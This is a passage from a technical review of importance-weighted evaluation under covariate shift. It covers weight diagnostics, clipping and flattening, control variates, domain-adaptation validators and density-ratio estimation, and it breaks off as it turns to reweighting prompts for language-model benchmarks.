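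Chatterjee and Diaconis prefer to check the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest a cut-off such as 1%. When the sample is too small, one case tends to dominate the sum. In the coin example, the share detected the problem in small samples and was much more stable than the estimated standard error. They also tried it on random non-self-crossing paths across a 10-by-10 grid, where the share was above 0.2 at 1,000 paths and became small at around 10,000.

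They devised the missed-input example to show that their own measure can fail. In a test set without the heavy input, the largest share is 1/200, or 0.5%, which passes. The average over many fresh test sets would be 2.4%, because about one in fifty would include the heavy input, but an evaluator can't draw more test sets. With a million inputs instead of 10,000, even the average would pass.

The 1% cut-off is also very strict for small test sets. With 100 cases or fewer, the largest weight's share can't fall below 1%, and with 200, no weight may exceed twice the average. Passing doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate either. In the blog post *importance sampling with infinite variance*, Xi'an found an example where both the share and the effective sample size could look fine just before a very large weight appeared.

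### Fitting the tail

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest weights to judge how much larger the unseen ones might be. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the top 20% of the weights or the top 3√n, whichever is fewer, where n is the number of test cases. The fitted shape, k̂, measures how slowly the tail falls off. If k̂ is above 0.5, the weights appear to have infinite variance, and if it is above 1, their mean appears infinite too. The estimate is acceptable if k̂ is below both 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), which is 0.5 for 100 cases, 0.57 for 200 and 0.63 for 500. These limits assume that the evaluator has also smoothed the largest weights.

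The method can flag an unreliable estimate even when the weights have an upper limit. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed source and compared them with a normal target in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights were always bounded, but with enough dimensions k̂ rose above 0.7 as the effective sample size collapsed. The method would also flag the coin example, where the weights in a typical test set of 500 give a k̂ well above 1.

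The fit is imprecise with a few hundred cases, since 200 cases supply only 40 weights for it. Stan's *pareto diagnostics*, a guide to the software, illustrates the effect with simulated draws from a distribution with infinite variance. With 4,000 draws, k̂ was 0.69 and the recommended minimum sample size was about 1,700. With 400 of them, k̂ was 0.64, just over the limit of 0.62, and the recommended minimum was about 560.

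Equal weights have no tail to fit, so this method also fails on the missed-input example. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they have not seen it in any simulation or application except with very small samples. Most of their examples use thousands of draws and continuous distributions, whereas a test set of 200 with a few rare categories is much closer to the missed-input example.

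### Checks for a few hundred cases

| Check | Coin example, typical set of 500 | Missed input, set of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight (should be 1) | about 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Estimated standard error, flawless model | about 0.1 | 0 |
| Effective sample size | 3 or 4 | 200 |
| Largest weight's share | about half | 0.5% |
| Pareto k̂ | well above 1 | no tail to fit |
| Target cases with a larger weight than any test case | over 80% | half |

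With a few hundred cases, a bad result on any of these checks is a good reason to reject the estimate, but a good effective sample size, largest share or k̂ gives little information about inputs that the test set has missed. The average weight is easy to compute and worth checking whenever the weights are known exactly.

The check in the last row of the table needs some unlabelled cases from the target, which many evaluators already have. The evaluator computes their weights and counts how many exceed the largest weight in the test set. In the missed-input example, 20 target cases would almost certainly include the heavy input, since each has an even chance of being it. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) reports the effective sample size alongside a similar check, which compares generated samples with a small independent reference set from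 the target. It warns that good coverage doesn't show that the proportions within the covered regions are right.

The size of the target sample limits what this check can find. Even if all 300 cases in a target sample resemble something in the test set, up to 1% of the target distribution could still resemble nothing in the test set, at 95% confidence.

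## Ten thousand small validation sets: skewed estimates, wrong model choices and attempted repairs

An importance-weighted estimate can be unbiased, with finite variance and an adequate effective sample size, and still be too low on most test sets. Kouw and Loog demonstrated this with a single normally distributed feature that has mean 0 in both source and target, and a standard deviation of 0.75 in the source and 1 in the target. Labels are +1 or −1, and the probability of +1 at x is Φ(x), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A fixed linear classifier multiplies x by 1/(2√π), or about 0.28, and its loss is the squared difference between this product and the label. Its true average loss on the target is 1 − 3/(4π), or about 0.76.

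Kouw and Loog drew 10,000 validation sets at each size from 2 to 64 cases and computed the estimate with the true weights. Most sets gave an estimate somewhat below the true loss, and a minority gave one far above it. With two cases per set, twice as many estimates fell below the average as above it. The errors cancel overall, so the high estimates must have missed by twice as much on average as the low ones. The imbalance shrank as the sets grew. (The paper's abstract has the two directions reversed, but its histograms and main text agree with this account.)

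An evaluator with one small validation set would therefore usually overestimate this classifier's performance. Kouw and Loog report that the skew reverses when the source is wider than the target. They also expect problems with more features to need more validation data.

### Finite variance, infinite skewness

The weight in this example is w(x) = 0.75 · exp(0.389x²). It is 0.75 at the centre, 3.6 at x = 2 and 25 at x = 3. The average of its k-th power under the source is

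E[wᵏ] = 0.75^(k−1)/√(2π) · ∫ exp(−(0.889 − 0.389k) · x²) dx.

For k = 2 the bracket is 0.111, so the integral is finite and the second moment is 0.75 · √4.5 = 1.59. In a large sample, the effective sample size is then 63% of the cases, which few evaluators would question. For k = 3 the bracket is −0.278, so the integrand grows with x and the third moment is infinite.

Skewness depends on the third moment, while the effective sample size depends only on the first two. As shown above, the source's spread must exceed 0.71 times the target's for the weights to have a finite second moment. By the same integral, the thresholds are 0.82 for the third moment and 0.87 for the fourth. The fourth moment determines how much the average squared weight varies between samples, so at a ratio of 0.75, where the fourth moment is infinite, the computed effective sample size is unstable.

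The loss doesn't vanish far from the centre, so the estimate's theoretical skewness is infinite at every sample size. The histogram still becomes symmetric as the validation sets grow, because the estimate's variance is finite, which is enough for the central limit theorem to apply.

Much of the skew in small sets comes from less extreme inputs. A case at x = 2 has a 98% chance of the label +1, which gives a weighted loss of 0.67. With the label −1, the weighted loss is 8.7, more than eleven times the true average. Most small sets contain no such case with the label −1, and the few that do give very high estimates. Squared loss is skewed even without weights, but Kouw and Loog's formula for skewness multiplies the cubed loss by the squared weight, so large weights amplify the skew.

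The standard error does not indicate a problem here. Integrating the squared weighted loss gives a standard error of 0.38/√n for the weighted estimate, compared with 0.39/√n for n labelled cases from the target. The weighted estimate is slightly more precise because this classifier's loss is small where the weights are large.

### How a skewed estimate picks the wrong model

Evaluators often use validation data to choose between models. In cross-validation, they divide the labelled cases into parts, train on all but one part, measure the loss on the part left out, and repeat until every part has had its turn. They then pick the setting with the lowest average loss. Under covariate shift this favours models that suit the source. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proposed importance-weighted cross-validation in 2007 as a remedy. It multiplies each held-out loss by the weight of its case. If each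 part is a single case, the score is

(1/n) · Σⱼ w(xⱼ) · ℓ(h₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ),

where h₋ⱼ is the model trained without case j and ℓ is the loss. That model has not seen case j, so the reweighting identity applies to it. Kimura and Hino show that the expected score equals the target loss of a model trained on n − 1 cases, which is nearly the loss of one trained on all n.

A score that is right on average can still rank models badly in one small sample. In the day and night example, a night image counts as much as 19 day images. The first model gets 90 of the 95 day images and three of the five night images right. Suppose a second model gets 75 day images and four night images right. Its weighted accuracy is 79%, against 77% for the first model, because one more correct night image outweighs 15 fewer correct day images.

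Kouw and Loog tested the effect on regularisation, which constrains a model's coefficients so that it doesn't fit noise. Their version adds a number λ to the classifier's coefficient, and the best value of λ on the target is 0.28. For each validation set, they chose the λ with the lowest weighted loss. With two cases per set, this λ was about 1 too high for sets with low loss estimates and about 2 too low for sets with high estimates. With 32 or more cases, the two groups differed very little.

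Two cases, at x = 0.5 and x = 1 with weights 0.83 and 1.11, show how this happens. The weighted loss is lowest when the coefficient equals Σwxy/Σwx².

| Labels | Estimated loss of the original classifier (true value 0.76) | Chosen λ (best value 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| +1 and −1 | 1.21 | −0.81 |

If both cases have their likely labels, the estimated loss is low, and a steeper classifier would fit them even better. At x = 1, the second case has its unlikely label 16% of the time. The estimated loss is then high, and the best-fitting slope has the wrong sign.

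Weighting is only part of the reason for these choices, because two labelled cases from the target would also be a poor basis for choosing λ. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so it shows that weighted validation is unreliable with very few cases, but not how much of the problem comes from weighting.

### Capping and flattening the weights

The simplest repair is clipping, which lowers every weight above some limit to that limit. In Kouw and Loog's example, a limit of 3 cuts the second moment from 1.59 to 1.10 and makes all higher moments finite. The clipped weights average 0.976 instead of 1, so an importance-weighted accuracy would be at most 2.4 points too low. This bias is small, but it grows quickly when more of the target distribution lies where the weights are large.

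Another repair, flattening (also called tempering), raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the weights unchanged and 0 makes them all equal. Relative weights, which Kimura and Hino also describe, replace the source density in the denominator with a mixture of source and target. If the target's share of the mixture is λ, no weight can exceed 1/λ.

All of these make the estimate steadier by measuring performance on a different mix of cases. The table applies two of them to the day and night test set, dividing by the total weight each time. The bias is the difference from the true target accuracy, assuming the model's true accuracy is 95% on day images and 60% on night images. The standard errors treat the numbers of day and night images as fixed.

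| Weights | Night images' share of the weight | Estimate | Effective sample size | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 77% | 19 | 0 | 11.0 points |
| Clipped at 5 | 33% | 83% | 37 | 5.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Square root | 19% | 88% | 72 | 10.9 points | 4.5 points |
| None | 5% | 93% | 100 | 15.6 points | 2.4 points |

Flattening the weights raises the effective sample size even as it moves the estimate away from the right answer, so the effective sample size is a poor guide to how much to flatten. With 100 images, the typical error, which combines bias and standard error, is 11.0 points for full weights, 9.4 for clipped weights and 11.8 for square roots, so clipping is slightly better. With 1,000 images in the same proportions, the typical error is 3.5 points for full weights and 6.3 for clipped ones, because more data reduces the standard error but not the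 bias. The evaluator can't calculate that bias because it depends on the night accuracy, which five night images are too few to estimate well.

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* accepts flattening to reduce variance but warns that a flattened ratio generally no longer corresponds to the same target. Jiao and colleagues proved their convergence rates for full weights but ran their experiments with flattened ones.

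Flattening the weights is easier to justify in training, where a model of the right form converges to the same answer whatever the power. In evaluation the model is fixed, so any power below 1 shifts the estimate unless the model's accuracy is unrelated to the weights.

Recent work on choosing the power concerns training. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used a linear model and learned weights to predict birth weights from 50 to 200 labelled American birth records from 2016. They repeated the comparison 1,000 times at each sample size. The figures below show how much higher each method's squared error was, on average, than that of the best method in each repetition, in thousandths of a square kilogram.

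| Method | 50 records | 100 records | 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 11.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Full weights | 14.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Weights clipped at the 90th percentile | 14.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Power chosen by weighted cross-validation | 11.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Average over several powers | 10.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Weighted cross-validation chose powers that did better than either no weights or full weights at every sample size, including 150 records. This is evidence for the method, although the differences are small. Full weights did worse than none at every size, and clipping barely helped. Averaging the models fitted with different powers did best, which suggests that choosing a single power from so few records is unreliable. Weighted cross-validation still scores each candidate with the full weights, so their variance also affects the choice of power.

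Astronomers have used flattened weights for evaluation as well. Valença, Nakazono and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts*, compared models that estimate a quasar's redshift, a measure related to its distance, from its brightness in different colours. They had 13,538 test quasars with redshifts measured from spectra, but wanted to know how the models would do on candidates without spectra. Full weights reduced the effective sample size to about 1.6% of the test set, or roughly 220 quasars, so they also reported results with the weights raised to the power 0.36, chosen to give an effective sample size of 30% of the test set.

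The choice of power changed the comparison between models. One score was the average logarithm of the probability density a model gave to the true redshift, where higher is better. Without weights, FlexZBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored −0.03 and a simple linear model scored −1.03. With a power of 0.36, the scores were −0.46 and −1.05. With full weights, they were −1.00 and −0.96, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.06, so FlexZBoost's advantage had disappeared.

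Flattening the weights changes the quantity being estimated, not just the precision of the estimate. For TabPFN 2.5, the strongest model overall, full weights lowered the score from 0.19 to −0.76, while flattened weights lowered it only to −0.18, about two-fifths of that drop. Valença and colleagues sensibly report all three sets of results and treat the full-weight figures as a noisier estimate for the target. They had no redshifts for the target quasars, so they couldn't check which figures were most accurate.

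### Using the known average weight

True weights average 1 over the source, and self-normalising rescales the sample weights so that they also average 1. Dividing by the total weight adds a small bias and can increase the variance. In Kouw and Loog's example, the weighted loss is fairly stable because high weights go with low losses. The total weight varies much more, so dividing by it raises the large-sample standard error from 0.38/√n to 0.67/√n.

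Self-normalising also doesn't change which model is chosen when all candidates are scored on the same cases with the same weights, because it divides every candidate's score by the same number.

Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2019), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias*, use the known average as a control variate. This is a quantity that varies along with the estimate and has a known expected value, so its deviation from that value can indicate which way the estimate is off. Their estimate is

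(1/n) · Σ [wᵢℓᵢ − β(wᵢ − 1)],

where ℓᵢ is the loss on case i. The best β is the covariance of the weighted loss with the weight, divided by the variance of the weight. It multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between weighted loss and weight. For a fixed β the estimate remains unbiased. In practice β comes from the same cases, which adds a bias proportional to 1/n.

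The correction fully fixes the score of the flawless model that got 128% on a test set with eight night images. The model's weighted score on each image equals the image's weight, so β is 1. The average weight is 1.28, and subtracting the excess of 0.28 gives 100%. The correction doesn't help with the original day and night test set, where the weights already average exactly 1 and the problem is having only five night images.

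A control variate would also do little in Kouw and Loog's example, where the correlation between weight and weighted loss works out at 0.09, so even the best β would reduce the variance by less than 1%. It can't guarantee a finite variance either. Kouw and colleagues found that the corrected variance still diverges as the source narrows, although more slowly.

Their main experiment tested the correction in cross-validation. In each of 100,000 repetitions, they drew 50 labelled source cases and 1,000 unlabelled target cases, each with two features. The source distribution was narrower than the target distribution, and its mean was one unit lower on the first feature. They learned the weights by fitting a normal distribution to each sample, then used five-fold cross-validation to choose among 200 regularisation strengths for a linear classifier. They retrained the classifier on all 50 source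 cases and measured its loss on the target.

Averaged over all repetitions, the corrected and uncorrected methods were almost equally good. In the tenth of repetitions with the most variable weights, the corrected method still chose well, but the uncorrected one chose much worse regularisation strengths. The correction can change the ranking of candidates because β differs between them. On a second dataset, used to predict high-ozone days from weather measurements, the corrected method was better both overall and in the worst tenth. Two other ways of learning the weights gave similar results on the simulated data.

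This is good evidence that the correction makes weighted cross-validation safer when a few weights are large, and it takes almost no extra computation. However, the experiment didn't include unweighted cross-validation, so it can't show whether weighting was worthwhile. The p-values are tiny, some around 10⁻³⁰, mostly because of the number of repetitions, so they are weak evidence of a large benefit.

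A regression model can supply a stronger control variate. In *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, Lam, Li and Prusty (2020) predict the outcome for each target case and use the weights only to correct the prediction errors. This approach is related to doubly robust estimation.

### Choosing adapted models without target labels

The largest tests of weighted validation come from domain adaptation, which trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data to work on the target data. Researchers may train hundreds of versions and then need a validator, a score for picking the best one without target labels.

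*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed Deep Embedded Validation (DEV). DEV computes the weights from features the adapted model has learned, where source and target should be closer together than in the raw images, and adds the same control variate. The paper used several validators to choose among versions of one method on VisDA, a benchmark with computer-generated source images and real target images, and among versions of another method on the smaller Office-31 benchmark.

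| Validator | Accuracy of the chosen model, VisDA | Average accuracy, Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted source loss | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Weights from pre-trained features | 54.7% | 83.7% |
| DEV without the control variate | 70.2% | not reported |
| DEV | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| Target labels | 72.6% | 88.2% |

Ordinary weighted validation slightly improved model selection on Office-31 but seriously harmed it on VisDA. Kaichao You and colleagues attribute the harm to unstable weights caused by the large gap between rendered and real images. DEV nearly matched selection with target labels on both benchmarks.

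Later benchmarks were much less favourable to DEV. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, saved a million model versions from ten adaptation methods and 31 source-target pairs. They compared each validator's ranking with the true target accuracies, giving extra importance to versions near the top. Unweighted source accuracy was the best validator on average for six of the ten methods, and the best on two of the benchmark collections, including Office-31. On some other tasks it failed badly by ranking the unadapted model above adapted ones.

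DEV's scores sometimes approached infinity because of its control variate, which adds a correction equal to β times the difference between the average weight and 1. The formula for β divides by the variance of the weights, which is close to zero when the weights are nearly equal. True weights that are nearly equal would average close to 1, so the correction would stay small. Learned weights can be nearly equal but average, say, 0.9, and then a huge β multiplies a difference of 0.1. Musgrave and colleagues proposed a version that rescales the weights by the largest one, and it beat DEV on the two collections where source accuracy did well.

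Weighting on a model's own features is also risky because adaptation often tries to make source and target features indistinguishable. If it succeeds, every weight is close to 1 and the weighted score is close to the source accuracy, even if the model has matched source cats with target dogs. In that case, the covariate shift assumption fails in the feature space, and no control variate can detect the failure.

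Ordinary importance weighting did better in a broader benchmark, *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024). It tested 20 adaptation methods that don't train deep networks, on images, text, tables and brain signals, and measured how well each validator's score correlated with accuracy on the target data.

| Validator | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target labels | 0.98 |
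| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | 0.56 |
| MixVal | 0.34 |
| DEV and two entropy-based scores | at most 0.06 |

Circular validation adapts a model to the target, labels the target cases with its predictions, and then adapts back to the source to check whether it recovers the original labels. MixVal checks whether predictions stay consistent on mixtures of target cases. Importance weighting came second, but a weighted accuracy close to 100% could still correspond to a true accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%.

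The correlation of 0.56 also combines many datasets. Some are easier than others in both source and target, which would produce a correlation even if the score didn't separate good models from bad ones within a dataset. Lalou and colleagues didn't include plain source accuracy among their validators, and Musgrave and colleagues didn't include importance weighting on the original inputs, so we can't tell from either benchmark whether ordinary weights work better than ignoring the shift.

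These benchmarks test more than the effect of variable weights. Lalou and colleagues think the image datasets probably involve support shift, which even perfect weights can't correct. The results are therefore more relevant to an evaluator who must choose a model under an unknown kind of shift than to one who knows that only the mix of cases has changed.

Model selection remains a weak point. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026), a benchmark of domain adaptation for medical images, found that the candidates usually included a good adapted model but that validators didn't reliably pick it. Most validators' scores correlated only weakly with target performance when choosing across methods, and many tended to rank worse models higher. Many validators picked a model that did worse on the target than one trained on the source alone.

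## Learning the weights from two samples that barely overlap

An evaluator who has a sample from each distribution but no formula for either must estimate the weights. The most common method trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Pool n_s source cases with n_t target cases, label each with its origin, and fit a model for the probability p(x) that a case with input x came from the target. In the pooled data the odds are

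p(x) / (1 − p(x)) = (n_t / n_s) · t(x)/s(x),

so the weight is

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) · p(x) / (1 − p(x)).

Suppose the evaluator has the 100 test images from the day and night example and 200 unlabelled target images, half of them taken at night. The pooled data contain 100 night images from the target and 5 from the test set, so the odds that a night image came from the target are 20. Multiplying by 100/200 to correct for sample size gives the correct weight of 10. For day images the odds are 100 to 95 and the weight is 0.526. Without the correction, both weights would be twice as large and the importance-weighted accuracy would be 155%, but the self-normalised estimate would not change.

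A classifier can assign nearly every case to the right sample and still give poor weights, because the weights depend on the exact probabilities. With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a probability of 0.999 gives 999.

### Fitting the ratio directly

Other methods don't use a classifier. Kernel mean matching chooses weights so that averages over the weighted source cases match averages over the target cases. Matching a few averages, such as the mean of each feature, doesn't determine the ratio, so, as Kimura and Hino explain, the method uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, to match all moments at once.

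KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, minimises the divergence between the target and the reweighted source, which amounts to maximising the average log weight of the target cases while keeping the average weight of the source cases at 1. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) describes a version in which the log weight is linear in the features. This version divides the weights by their source average, so they always average 1 on the source cases, and that average is no evidence that the weights are right.

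Least-squares importance fitting minimises the average squared difference between the estimated weight r(x) and the true weight over the source. The true weight is unknown, but expanding the square gives

(average of r² over the source) − 2 · (average of r over the target) + a constant,

and the evaluator can compute both averages from the samples.

### When the samples are too easy to separate

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, studied what happens when a classifier separates the samples almost perfectly. In their simplest example there is one feature with mean 0 in both distributions. Take the broad distribution, with standard deviation 1, as the source and the narrow one, with standard deviation one millionth, as the target. The log weight is then

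ln w(x) = 13.8 − c · x²,

where c is about 5 × 10¹¹. Rhodes and colleagues fixed the constant at its true value, so the classifier had to estimate only c. They drew 10,000 cases from each distribution and found the best c by grid search, which ruled out a wrong model or a faulty optimiser as the cause of any error. The estimate was still far off.

This happens because there is a gap between the two samples. Nearly all target cases lie within 0.000003 of zero, while the closest of 10,000 source cases is typically about 0.0001 from zero. Any curve that drops from high to low odds between those two distances separates the samples, so very different values of c give almost the same loss. The value of c that minimizes the loss depends mainly on where the closest source case falls, and in a typical sample it is around a hundred times too small. A source case at 0.00001 would then get a weight of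 about 600,000, although its true weight is practically zero.

Rhodes and colleagues found that the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially, and two other loss functions had the same problem.

### Intermediate distributions

Their repair replaces one easy classification task with several harder ones. It builds intermediate data sets between target and source and writes the ratio as a product. With three intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and p₃,

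t/s = (t/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · (p₂/p₃) · (p₃/s).

To make an intermediate case, the method pairs a random target case x_t with a random source case x_s and computes √(1 − a²) · x_t + a · x_s. Raising a from 0 to 1 moves the data gradually from target to source. A separate classifier learns the density ratio for each pair of neighbouring distributions, and the evaluator multiplies these ratios.

In the one-feature example, this method with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. In a second test, on normal distributions with up to 320 features, a single classifier became severely inaccurate once the Kullback-Leibler divergence exceeded about 20, while the telescoping method stayed accurate up to about 80.

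An accurate ratio doesn't add source cases where the target lies. In the one-feature example, a test set of 10,000 source cases has about a 2% chance of containing any within three target standard deviations of zero. The divergence in this example is 13.3, so the sample-size rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis requires about 600,000 labelled cases even with perfect weights. At a divergence of 20, the requirement is nearly 500 million. Reweighting a small test set therefore becomes unworkable well before the shift is large enough for telescoping to be most useful.

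The telescoping method trains each classifier on two neighbouring distributions, but then applies all of them to the same input, which may lie far from most of their training data. Rhodes and colleagues noted this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) showed in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* that it can cause large errors. They instead train one classifier to distinguish the source, the target and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap both. The classifier's target score minus its source score gives the log ratio.

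The table shows estimates of the divergence, the average log weight of a target case. The first two rows use one normally distributed feature and 100,000 samples. The third uses 40 features.

| Example | True value | One classifier | Telescoping | Multi-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 3 apart | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| Means 4 apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 features, shifted means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |

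The multi-class method did much better, but the errors are on a log scale. An error of 3 in the average log weight means a typical weight is off by a factor of about 20, and an error of 20 means a factor of nearly 500 million. Srivastava and colleagues give no error bounds and say the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the results.

Later methods use a continuous path instead of a few intermediate steps. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) describes this development. Following the path usually requires compute-intensive numerical integration, which *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces with a single-step approximation. Weak overlap remains a problem for some new methods. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions* (2026) warns that its estimator may struggle when the distributions overlap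 little, and suggests plotting the log ratios of both samples to look for extreme values. An evaluator can make the same plot with any learned weights.

### A hundred cases from each side, and 300 features

A classifier can perfectly separate two small samples even when their distributions overlap completely. Suppose an evaluator has 100 source and 100 target cases, each with 300 generic features, such as the outputs of an image network. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to get a case's score, which is its log odds of coming from the target. Choosing a score for each of the 200 cases gives 200 equations in 300 unknown coefficients. Unless some cases' features are linear combinations of other cases' features, these equations have a solution for any choice of scores, so the classifier can give every target case a positive score and every source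 case a negative one. It can do this even if both samples came from the same distribution, in which case every density-ratio weight should be 1.

Without a penalty on large coefficients, no best fit exists, because doubling the coefficients of a classifier that separates the two samples always lowers the loss. The relative weights are also undetermined. An evaluator can produce any chosen set of them by giving each source case a score equal to the logarithm of its chosen weight minus a large number, and each target case a score equal to that number. Increasing the number brings the loss as close to zero as the evaluator likes, whatever the chosen weights, so the self-normalised accuracy can be almost anything from 0 to 100%. Without a penalty, KLIEP with log-linear weights and least-squares fitting with linear weights have the same problem.

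A penalty gives a unique answer, but the estimate then depends on the penalty's strength. In the example of day and night images, suppose the classifier scores night images g higher than day images. Each night image then gets e^g times the weight of a day image. The coefficients grow as the penalty weakens, and the table assumes for simplicity that all scores grow in proportion. The model is again right on 90 of 95 day images and three of five night images.

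| Night score minus day score | Night weight / day weight | Estimated accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strongest penalty) | 1 | 93% | 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 90% | 89 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 85% | 47 |
| 2.94 (correct) | 19 | 77% | 19 |
| 5 | 148 | 64% | 6 |
| 10 (weak penalty) | 22,000 | 60% | 5 |

Every row but the first is compatible with perfect separation, so the classifier's accuracy can't show which of them is right. Its loss on held-out cases is a better guide, but with so few cases, several penalties may have similar losses yet give very different estimates.

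The rows above and below the correct one show opposite errors. Weights that are too flat leave the estimate close to the unweighted 93%, with a high effective sample size. Weights that are too extreme make the estimate depend on the five night images alone, and with more varied features it could depend on just one case. A low effective sample size can reveal the second error, but not the first. Weights can be too flat even with very simple data. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) notes that even for one-dimensional normal distributions, the estimated ratio can be far too small where the denominator's density is close to zero.

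Perfect separation does leave one sign in the unnormalised weights. When the two samples are the same size, every source case has odds below 1 and therefore a weight below 1, so the average weight is below its correct value of 1.

### Weights fitted on the test cases themselves

In the table, the classifier was trained on the same test cases that it then weighted. This is risky because each of them is labelled as a source case in training, and a flexible classifier can lower a case's odds of being a target case by memorising that label. The effect tends to be largest for source cases that resemble the target, which are the ones that should have large weights.

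Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting both samples into parts, fitting the weights with one part left out, and applying them to the source cases in that part. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) does this with census survey data in which source and target differ in age. In two source groups of roughly 450 and 550 people, the held-out weights averaged 1.06 and 1.03, the largest was 4.7, and the effective sample sizes were 75% and 79% of the cases. The procedure set the scale of the weights without using the held-out cases, so these averages didn't have to be close to 1. The shift was mild, though, and cross-fitting can't make 100 cases enough for 300 features. Coefficients on irrelevant features still add noise to the held-out weights and can make those weights too extreme.

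### More labelled cases, the same target sample

Collecting more labelled source cases doesn't remove the error from a small target sample. Suppose the evaluator estimates the target's share of night images from 50 unlabelled target images. If the true share is one half, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. The model's accuracy is about 35 points lower at night, so this adds 0.35 × 7.1 = 2.5 points to the uncertainty of the accuracy estimate.

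| Labelled source images | Standard error from source | Standard error from target | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.0 points | 2.5 points | 11.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

The 50 target images contribute little of the error when there are 100 labelled images, but almost all of the remaining error when there are a million. This example has only one attribute to estimate, and a ratio that depends on many features usually needs a much larger target sample.

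### Estimated weights that beat the true ones

Estimating the weights can also make the result more precise. In causal inference, researchers weight people by the inverse of their probability of receiving a treatment. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder proved in 2003 that weights from a flexible estimate of that probability can give a more precise estimate of the average treatment effect than weights from the true probability.

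The day and night example shows why. Suppose the evaluator knows that half the target consists of night images, and a test set of 100 happens to contain eight instead of the expected five. The true weights then add up to 128. Weights based on the observed proportions are 0.50/0.92 = 0.543 for day images and 0.50/0.08 = 6.25 for night images, which add up to 100. These estimated weights correct for the test set's chance surplus of night images, and the true weights do not. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is 1.1 points using the estimated weights, compared with 1.2 for the self-normalised estimate and 1.6 for the importance-weighted estimate, both using the true weights.

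The gain comes from fitting the weights on the test cases, which is safe here because there are only two groups and each has plenty of cases. In general, this requires a model for the weights that is correct or flexible enough to become correct as the data grow, a source that covers the target well, and a sample that is large relative to the number of quantities being estimated. A few hundred cases with 300 features don't meet these conditions.

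### What theory can guarantee for unbounded weights

Most earlier theory on learned weights assumed that the true weights have an upper limit. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove error bounds without that assumption. Their method first estimates the relative weight, which has the source-target mixture in its denominator. With α as the target's share of the mixture, it is

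φ = w / (αw + 1 − α),

which never exceeds 1/α. The method then caps the estimate just below that limit and converts it back with

w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ).

Converting relative weights to ordinary ones greatly magnifies errors in large weights. With α = 0.5, a relative weight of 1.90 corresponds to an ordinary weight of 19, and 1.95 corresponds to 39. The cap, which rises as the unlabelled samples grow, limits this problem.

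The guarantee requires a smooth relative weight, and its error bound shrinks with more data only if the weights have a finite moment of order higher than four. Kouw and Loog's example would not meet this condition, because its weights have an infinite third moment. The theorem also requires a minimum sample size. With a standard Gaussian kernel and 95% confidence, the minimum is at least 6,700 unlabelled cases from each distribution for the smoothest ratios and about 1.2 million for the roughest ones allowed. The proof needs samples this large, but the method may work with fewer. The theorem offers no guarantee to an evaluator with a few hundred cases.

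Liu and colleagues also study how errors in the weights affect a regression trained with them. Across the full range of smoothness they consider, the regression learns nearly as fast as it would with known weights only if the unlabelled samples grow faster than the labelled one. For the roughest ratios, ten times as many labelled cases require a hundred times as many unlabelled ones. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, find a similar pattern when the distribution of outcomes changes instead of the distribution of inputs. When there are too few samples to estimate the ratio well, the error in the ratio dominates the final error. Both results concern training, so they don't directly give a sample size for evaluating a fixed model.

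### Reweighting prompts for language models

Users' prompts change over time, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), a study of 81 models, links such changes to worse performance. An obvious response is to weight a benchmark's prompts by how common they are in use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes this weighting for benchmark subjects and for prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers.

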